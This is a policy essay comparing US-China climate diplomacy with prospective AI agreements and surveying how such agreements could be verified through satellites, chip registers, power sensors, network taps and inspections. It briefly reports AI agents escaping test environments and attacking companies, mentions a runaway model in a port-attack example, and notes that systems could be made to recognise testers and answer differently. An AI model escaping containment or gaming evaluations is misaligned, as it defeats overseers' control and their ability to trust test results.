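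Mitch McConnell, who was about to lead the Senate, called the 2014 deal an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without seeking the Senate's consent, which made it easier for the next president to leave.

The table shows what became of the main promises from this period and from the 2021 Glasgow declaration. China promised a carbon market in the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (Obama and Xi, 2015).

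| Promise | Made in | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| US: cut emissions 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | 2014 | Missed, with a cut of roughly a fifth |
| US: pay $3 billion into the Green Climate Fund | 2014 | Paid $2 billion |
| China: carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030 | 2014 | Not yet due, but on course |
| China: about 20% non-fossil energy by 2030 | 2014 | Reached about five years early |
| China: start a national carbon market in 2017 | 2015 | Trading began in 2021 |
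| China: write a national plan on methane | 2021 | Published in 2023 |

China has kept its climate promises better than the United States, though sometimes late. The International Energy Agency expects Chinese emissions to peak before 2030 under current policies, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026*. But China's targets were probably close to where its economy was already heading, so its record is weak evidence that Beijing would keep a promise that was harder to keep.

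### Glasgow, the suspension and Sunnylands

Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in June 2017, and the United States rejoined under Biden in February 2021. That April, Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, issued a joint statement committing their countries to cooperate on what they called the climate crisis (reproduced in Hou 2021, *Full text of China-US joint statement on climate crisis*). Relations were otherwise poor, and Kerry hoped to keep climate separate from the countries' other disputes.

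Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told US climate envoy John Kerry by video on 1 September 2021 that climate cooperation could not be kept separate from the wider relationship. He compared it to an oasis surrounded by desert, which would sooner or later turn to desert too. He said it was up to Washington to improve the relationship.

Beijing did not act on the warning at once. On 10 November 2021 Kerry and Xie announced the Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s. In it, the two countries agreed to form a joint working group of officials, and China promised a plan to reduce methane, a powerful greenhouse gas.

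Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022, and three days later Beijing suspended the climate talks along with several military and police channels. The suspension also halted the planned working group, according to Dialogue Earth's *The implications of the US and China suspending climate cooperation*. Climate policy had nothing to do with Taiwan, but Beijing probably suspended the talks because Biden valued them.

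Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022, so the suspension lasted a little over three months. The working group did not start operating until two years after Glasgow, once *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) had set out its work. Its topics included the energy transition, methane and deforestation (The Diplomatic Insight, 2023). At Sunnylands the two governments also backed a global effort to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030, which almost 200 countries endorsed at a UN summit the next month.

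The suspension of the talks did little visible damage to either country's domestic climate policy. Eleven days after it began, Biden signed the largest climate law in US history, and Chinese companies kept installing solar panels at a record pace. Both countries could continue without the talks because neither had made its cuts conditional on the other's. A mutual slowdown in AI would be much more fragile, since each government would be holding back only because the other was.

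### No working channel in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 8–9 May 2024, according to the *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. John Podesta, Kerry's successor, went to Beijing for more talks that September. Neither government has announced a meeting of the group since Trump returned to office in January 2025, though neither seems to have formally closed it.

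Trump ordered a second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention, the treaty under which the agreement was negotiated. In the podcast episode *Partners in Action (II)*, China's climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, said the withdrawal from Paris would hurt the world more than it would hurt the United States.

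The United States sent no official delegation to COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Democratic lawmakers and governors went anyway and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", according to *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026). They could not negotiate for the government. *UN climate meltdown raises new doubts about talks* (Geman, 2026) reports that the summit ended without an overarching deal.

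China has turned to other partners. Its environment minister said in June that the UN process would not "stop, or even slow down" because some countries were absent, according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026). A new climate working group with France held its first meeting in Beijing on 20 May, five days after Trump left the city, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Department of Treaty and Law of the Foreign Ministry* (2026).

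Belinda Schaepe of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air told Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* that Xi did not raise climate during his September visit to Washington. She took this as a sign that China was looking elsewhere for partners.

### Coal as a bargaining item

The September summit produced an energy deal. The White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's commerce ministry welcomed the purchases, but Beijing had not confirmed the volume days after the summit, according to *China’s ‘10 million tonnes’ US coal bet is about more than energy* (2026).

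The promise would be a small concession for China. It imported about 490 million tonnes of coal in 2025, so the American share would be about 2%. China bought more than 12 million tonnes from the United States in 2024 and almost none after the tariff dispute began in early 2025, according to Enerdata's *China agrees to import at least 10 Mt of US coal* (2026). Beijing is therefore offering to restore most of the trade that the dispute stopped, and it could stop that trade again.

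In November, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin declared that their countries would increase the production and supply of refined fuels. Bloomberg, cited by Carbon Brief, noted that the declaration contained no specifics or timelines.

The two governments are thus bargaining over fuel in their trade talks, but not over emissions. There is no public sign that either has offered a climate measure in return for anything on trade or AI. China would gain nothing from such an offer, because the Trump administration does not want Chinese emission cuts enough to make concessions for them.

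In 2022, Beijing could punish Washington by suspending the climate talks because Biden wanted them, but suspending them now would not trouble Trump. Similarly, the more Washington comes to value the AI dialogue, the more tempted Beijing will be to suspend it in a crisis.

### Seeing the harm

Governments have had a shared scientific account of climate change for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, has assessed the evidence since 1988, and member governments approve its summaries line by line. AI has no equally mature institution, as Yaqi Li points out in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). The UN appointed a scientific panel on AI in 2026 over American objections. Many of the worst possible harms from AI also haven't happened yet, so officials have to rely on tests and forecasts.

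The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues against the analogy partly because of this difference. According to the post, climate policy starts as a prisoner's dilemma but turns into a stag hunt as the damage mounts, because a stable climate becomes worth more to a country than polluting alone.

The post predicts no such change for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks, for three reasons. A lead in AI may grow with use, whereas nobody benefits from an overfished sea in the end. The race may have only one decisive round. And each side sees little of the other's failures. But like Katzke and Futerman, the post acknowledges that the danger of losing control could turn the race into a stag hunt.

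The history of climate diplomacy casts doubt on the first half of this argument. Climate damage is much easier to see than it was in 2014, yet the American government has left the talks. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a longtime climate campaigner observes that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to change on the scale of the problem. This is also a reason to doubt that a frightening AI accident would be enough to produce an agreement.

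The post's account of AI is too pessimistic as well. Developers release new models every few months, which gives governments many chances to respond to each other. Some failures also become public, including cases where AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked other companies.

Leaders' beliefs about a danger seem to matter more than how well scientists can measure it. Trump has called global warming a hoax but has at times sounded worried about AI, which helps explain why his administration talks to Beijing about AI, even though its dangers are less well understood. This reliance on leaders' beliefs also makes the AI talks vulnerable, because a later president could dismiss the risks of AI as Trump has dismissed global warming.

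### Military power and a rival's lead

A country can replace coal power stations with solar panels without weakening its military. The governments that negotiated the Kyoto Protocol even left fuel used in multilateral military operations out of national emissions totals. But a limit on frontier AI models could weaken a country's military, because those models can also find flaws in an enemy's networks or plan a military operation.

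Brundage and Werner think the two countries conflict over relative gains and the distribution of power. They think these issues are hard to separate from the shared benefits because AI has so many uses. They consider nuclear technology a closer comparison because it can produce either electricity or bombs.

A country's lead in clean energy also helps its rival, while a lead in AI may not. China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. Its clean-technology exports in 2026 should cut other countries' emissions by about 450 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to an analysis in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 29 October 2026*. These exports take sales from American panel makers but help Americans who worry about the climate. If China led in AI models that can hack, American networks would be in more danger. A Chinese lead in safety methods would be more like the solar case, since an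 American company could copy a better way of keeping an agent inside its test environment.

Solar panels also helped climate diplomacy by letting governments cut emissions without giving up electricity, and the sacrifice shrank as panels became cheaper. AI has no such substitute. *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that people expect AI to bring large new benefits, such as cures for diseases, so the case for restraint is harder to make than it was for fossil fuels. The nearest equivalent to cheap solar power would be cheap, effective safety research. If developers could make a model safe without delaying it much, their governments would need fewer concessions from each other.

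### Who can free-ride

A country free-rides when it benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing. Suppose a country must pay $50 to avoid a tonne of emissions that would do $200 of damage worldwide. If a tenth of that damage would fall on the country itself, cutting the tonne saves it $20, so it loses $30 overall. If two such countries each cut a tonne, each saves $40 but still loses $10. Each gains only if a third such country joins.

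If each of the two countries would instead suffer a fifth of the damage, a country acting alone would still lose $10, but under a deal each would spend $50 and avoid $80 in damage. A two-country agreement is therefore much easier when those countries suffer most of the harm. The risk of an AI-related military accident between them may be closer to this second case, and the risk of an AI-related epidemic closer to the first.

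The number of countries causing the harm matters too. The United States and China build nearly all frontier AI models, but most carbon dioxide emissions come from other countries, even though these two produce over 40% of the world's total. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI could be the more manageable problem because it involves a handful of frontier laboratories and a dozen or two important states, rather than billions of emitters. That advantage shrinks whenever a developer publishes a powerful open model.

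China asked for lighter climate duties because it was poorer, and the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted China. The Paris Agreement avoided this problem by letting each country choose its own target. China may make a similar request on AI, asking for lighter limits or more computing power because it is behind. Letting each country choose its own commitments would suit an exchange of testing methods, but not a pause, because each government could choose a limit above anything it had planned to build.

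### Solar panels and electric cars

Trade disputes over clean technology did not stop the climate talks. The United States put duties on Chinese solar panels in 2012 and widened them in December 2014, a month after the joint announcement in Beijing. In May 2024, five days after the climate working group met in Washington, Biden announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars and doubled the tariff on solar cells to 50%. Podesta still travelled to Beijing that September.

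The disputes did limit what cooperation could achieve. Tariffs made it more expensive for Americans to cut emissions with Chinese equipment. The Diplomat's *Protecting the Global Climate Agenda in an Era of China-US Competition* (2025) lists rising trade barriers among the problems that accompanied the collapse of cooperation. China has also become more protective of its lead. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 12 technologies for making solar products, at the same time as it proposed controls on AI technologies.

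This record is evidence that AI talks can survive ordinary tariffs, but weaker evidence that they can survive chip controls. The solar tariffs protected American manufacturers and left China free to build as many panels as it liked, whereas American chip controls are meant to slow the development of Chinese AI. A similar climate policy would have tried to stop China from building power stations, and it is hard to imagine Xi standing beside Obama in 2014 if Washington had been doing that.

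### Suspensions and elections

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, cited China's 2022 suspension of climate talks in the newsletter ChinaTalk as a warning for the AI talks. The warning is sound, but American elections have damaged climate cooperation more than Chinese suspensions have. China's suspension lasted about three months, while Trump's two rejections of the Paris Agreement have so far kept the United States out of serious climate diplomacy for about five and a half years.

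The AI dialogue also rests on agreements between presidents, so it could end the same way in January 2029. The Democrats' promise to return to the Paris Agreement gives Beijing reason to expect American policy to keep changing, and to avoid any AI concession it could not take back.

Li thinks AI research contacts are more durable than climate cooperation was, because they never depended on presidents. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of privately funded talks on AI since 2019. Participants wrote a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, published it in 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Such work could help officials define an incident, but Li acknowledges that it rarely reaches American policymakers.

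Kimmel asked two groups to rate 12 possible topics for the official AI talks: seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials were more pessimistic about achieving it, and saw a better than even chance of meaningful progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. Kimmel found the 13 people mainly through professional contacts, so their answers are only a rough guide.

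Solar panels that Chinese and American companies had already installed kept working after Beijing suspended the climate talks in 2022. A fix for a flaw in a widely used program would likewise keep protecting hospitals and ports in both countries even if their officials stopped meeting.

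## Whether either side could trust and check a promise

Most shared AI rules work only while both governments follow them. Verification is how each side checks that the other is complying. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator in the nuclear talks of the 1980s, considered verification good enough if it revealed a serious violation in time to respond and deny the violator any benefit.

By that standard, a rule needs more checking when cheating pays more and pays sooner.

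| Rule | What cheating would look like | What it would gain | Whether the other side would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to talk | Cancelling, or sending people who can't discuss anything | Very little | At once |
| Warning of incidents | Silence, delay or a misleading message | A hidden embarrassment or weakness | Usually, if the harm crosses the border |
| Exchanging testing practice | Sharing only old or weak methods | The other side's better methods | In part |
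| Keeping humans in military decisions | Letting software choose and strike | Speed in combat | Probably not |
| Limiting how developers train models | A secret data centre, or secret work in a known one | A stronger model than the rival's | Only with inspections and measurements |

### Warnings and tests

A warning is often easy for the receiver to check. In the port example, Chinese engineers can already see the attack. If Washington tells them which rented servers the runaway model is using, they can compare the list with their own records in minutes. If Washington says nothing, investigators may still trace the attack to the American company later. Silence would spare Washington some embarrassment but risk Chinese retaliation for an attack Washington never ordered.

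If an accident stayed inside an American laboratory, Beijing might never learn of it and would miss a useful lesson, but China would not be in danger. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), considers a more ambitious arrangement in which governments monitor computers to detect AI emergencies. It rates this as unverifiable now and only a "maybe" after five years of serious effort. The incident channel is much less demanding because the government that had the accident reports it.

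Cheating on an exchange of tests would be harder to spot. Each government could try the other's methods on its own models and see whether they revealed anything, but it could not tell what the other had withheld. Test results also go out of date because, as Singer points out, models change after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. That is a minor problem while the governments only compare methods, but a serious one if a test result decides whether a company may sell its model.

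A rule on released models would be easier to check in China than in the United States. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and test it, but the leading American models run on their makers' computers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a dishonest company might recognise testers and give them different answers. Testing public products also reveals nothing about models that a company or an army uses privately.

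### Human involvement in military decisions

A drone that waits for a person's approval to attack looks exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a single software setting, which a soldier could change after an inspector leaves. Inspectors who read the software would also learn how the drone finds its targets and how to fool it, so neither military is likely to let them.

The temptation to cheat is strong because a drone that needs a person's approval to strike becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link, and waiting for approval takes time. Even after a strike, the other side might not be able to tell whether anyone approved it. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work.

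Each military could keep a sealed electronic record of strike approvals and open the relevant part if the other side disputed a strike. This would make it harder to invent an approval afterwards, but it would not show whether the officer had studied the target or had approved strikes too quickly to consider each one.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is just as hard to check, but it needs less checking because few leaders would want software to start a nuclear war without their approval. The Shenzhen understanding reported by Bessent relies much more on trust because it covers many decisions in which removing the human could help win a battle.

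### Finding hidden data centres

A limit on training offers the largest reward for cheating. The United States leads China by about seven months, and if China trained in secret for a month before the United States found out, it might shorten that lead by a month. Six months of undetected training could remove most of it.

Training the most advanced AI models takes a lot of equipment, which helps inspectors. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a secret training run of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations. Finishing it within two years would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would use as much electricity as 26,000 American homes.

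According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can use cooling equipment to reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The paper cites an image-recognition program that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with a hundred chips can fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government hid the cooling.

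A developer could also divide the work among many small sites that train separately and occasionally exchange results. Dividing 20,000 chips into groups of 16 would take 1,250 sites. Parshall finds that even one such site uses about 20 times as much electricity as a typical American home, day and night, which makes it conspicuous among shops and offices that close in the evening.

Electricity companies already search for loads like this. At the peak, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly as much as 16 AI chips. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power it billed for, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. An AI site hidden behind a factory's meter would be harder to find. Parshall estimates that checking many such cases would take about 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as American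 workplace-safety inspectors do.

But Parshall is mainly concerned with private developers hiding from their own government. China's main grid companies belong to the state, so if Washington suspected a secret Chinese government project, it would have to ask Beijing for the electricity records. Grid data would therefore help each government police its own companies more than it would help the two governments check each other.

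### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors could instead start by counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave around a million unaccounted for, still 50 times as many as the secret project Parshall describes would need. As China makes more of its own chips, a reliable count would also require inspectors in Chinese factories.

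Once inspectors have a register of a company's chips, they can check a random sample of them. Suppose the company has secretly moved 1% of its chips. If inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so they would discover the deception about 95% of the time, whether the company owned 50,000 chips or a million.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The paper is about enforcing export controls, but a joint inspectorate could use the same method.

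A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip replies using a secret key built into it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide network of these servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing the technology, and a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously backed a bill in March 2026 that would require location checks on exported chips. The method does not work while a chip is switched off in a warehouse, and a skilled smuggler might fake the delay.

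In-person visits are more reliable, but people can deceive inspectors too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the prosecutors, the men filled a data centre with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors switch machines on as well as read their labels.

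### Checking what known chips are doing

A declared data centre may be answering customers' questions, which an agreement allows, or training a forbidden model. Electricity use can help distinguish the two uses. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls at the same rate. Answering questions produces a much less regular pattern.

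*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a power meter outside the building detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, but the meter still caught at least 87% of those runs within a day. Small experiments suggested that training disguised this way would need about two to four times as much computing. Other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm could set off false alarms, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre of this kind.

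A sensor on each chip can be more precise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electrical patterns of one Nvidia chip doing permitted work, then looked for any that differed from them. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of hidden training, typically within three seconds, but gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the readings before acting on them.

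The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point. In Kimpson's test, slipping 90 seconds of training into them was enough to make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training, without any sign that it had stopped working. Inspectors would have to control the chip while they made the recordings.

Network taps could provide stronger evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a device to every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The device turns the data into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data but does not reveal their contents. An inspector later asks for the original data from a randomly chosen moment. If the data match the hash, a secure computer checks whether the work was allowed and reports only the answer. Cankaya and colleagues think a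 small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Harack and colleagues would put that secure computer in a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. China could then check an American company's work without seeing its model, and the United States could do the same with a Chinese company.

The most detailed evidence would come from the AI chips. Some can already produce a signed electronic record of the software they are running. But Beijing has alleged that Nvidia's chips may contain backdoors, and Washington would hardly trust a record from a Huawei chip. Harack and colleagues also say that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate verification devices could be much simpler, and engineers from both countries could make and inspect them together.

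### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification: features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 40% chance of revealing a violation and they worked independently, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would reveal it. The real figure would be lower, because a government that controlled a building and its staff could defeat several layers at once.

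The methods that rely on people could start soonest. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points to the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would need it, but Beijing would probably call the offer espionage.

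Scher also recommends surprise inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no member may refuse. No member has ever requested one, perhaps because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing. China has accepted hundreds of routine inspections under that convention and has allowed American officials to visit companies that buy controlled goods. After such checks, the Commerce Department removed 27 Chinese companies from a warning list in August 2023. Beijing can evidently accept inspectors when the benefit is clear, although a chip buyer is much less sensitive than a laboratory training China's best model.

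Inspecting chips would not stop developers from finding better methods. Scher cites a study in which about half of the advances behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. A limit on computing power would therefore weaken over time as researchers learned to do more with fewer chips.

| Method | What it can show | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Most large data centres that nobody has hidden | Now |
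| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, if someone talks | Now, with uncertain results |
| Visits and random chip checks | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Within about a year |
| Location checks by message delay | Whether a working chip is near a trusted server | Within about a year |
| Power sensors | Whether declared chips are training a model | After trials in real data centres |
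| Network taps and a neutral data centre | Whether declared work followed the rules | Several years |
| New features in chips | Detailed records of what each chip did | Several years, if both sides trust the maker |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. The 2026 experiments are encouraging, but they were limited to one chip and to simulated buildings, so an agreement signed in Miami could not rely on them.

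### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal business secrets for its own companies. They did not ban ordinary spying. They also did not appoint inspectors, so the best public evidence of whether they kept the promise came from security firms that protected the victims.

CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government attacked seven of its customers in technology and pharmaceuticals within three weeks, starting the day after the announcement. But in June 2016 another firm, FireEye, found that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen by about 90% since mid-2014. The fall began more than a year before the promise, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the military and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers.

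The improvement did not last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China was going well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men over a hacking campaign. They said the men had worked with China's state security ministry and stolen business secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries.

The agreement may have reinforced a decline in hacking that was already under way, and it gave American officials a standard to cite when hacking increased. Its wording also left room for excuses. The promise allowed hacking to help an air force but not a manufacturer, and a stolen jet engine design could help either. A rule against "major military actions" without human involvement would invite similar arguments about what counts as major.

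### Purchases under the Phase One deal

China's trade promise of January 2020 was much easier to check. In the "Phase One" deal with Trump, it agreed to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research institute, compared the targets with trade statistics in 2022:

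- China had committed to buy $502.4 billion in total.
- It bought $288.8 billion, or 57%.
- It bought none of the extra $200 billion.
- It reached 83% of its target for farm goods and 37% for energy.

The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall. The targets were also unrealistic from the start. But everyone could see each month that China was falling behind, and Washington still did not use the penalties in the agreement. The US Trade Representative opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, almost four years after the two-year period ended.

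Detection deters cheating on AI rules only if a government expects the other side to respond. Before agreeing to inspect data centres, the US and China would need to decide what happens when an inspector finds a violation.

### Hotlines without an answer

On 1 April 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not answer. The two militaries agreed to set up a direct telephone link in 2008, but Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that it had rung for hours in an empty room. Beijing refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, after the balloon incident in February 2023, and China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

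Chinese officers have long objected to crisis hotlines because they suspect that Americans will take more risks near China's coast if they can always call to calm a crisis. In a crisis, Chinese officials may also have to wait for the leadership to decide what they can say.

Military calls sometimes get through. General Mark Milley, America's top officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. The AI channel has a better chance of getting through than the military line in one respect, because a warning about a runaway model is useful to Beijing and does not make it easier for American ships to approach China.

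### American reversals

Beijing also accuses the United States of breaking promises. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. It has since sold the island tens of billions of dollars in weapons. American officials say the promise depended on China pursuing a peaceful settlement, but Beijing considers the sales a clear violation.

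The Iran nuclear agreement, which China, the United States and five other countries concluded in 2015, is a more troubling precedent for verification. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. A Chinese official could conclude that the United States might abandon an agreement even if China passed every inspection.

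A formal treaty would help only a little. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles, and inspectors from each country lived beside a missile factory in the other for 13 years. In 2019 Trump left the treaty over a newer Russian missile that Washington said violated it. Many other governments agreed that Russia had cheated, but American officials also complained that the treaty did not restrain China. Trump also left the Paris Agreement on climate twice.

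American AI policy changes even faster. Biden published worldwide limits on chip exports in January 2025, and Trump's administration scrapped them in May, just before companies had to comply. Two weeks after American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid in September 2025, Washington introduced the affiliates rule that helped set off the rare-earth crisis. MacCarthy and Schonander describe another reversal in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government restricted foreign access to it, and the company withdrew it from the public. The government later lifted that restriction but kept the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users.

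Inspections cannot remove doubt about whether a future government will keep a promise. A Chinese inspector in Texas could confirm that a data centre was idle today, but not that the next president would leave it idle. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to short stages. Each could promise to limit training for six months, with monthly checks and a fresh decision at the end, so that neither would have to trust a president who had not yet taken office.
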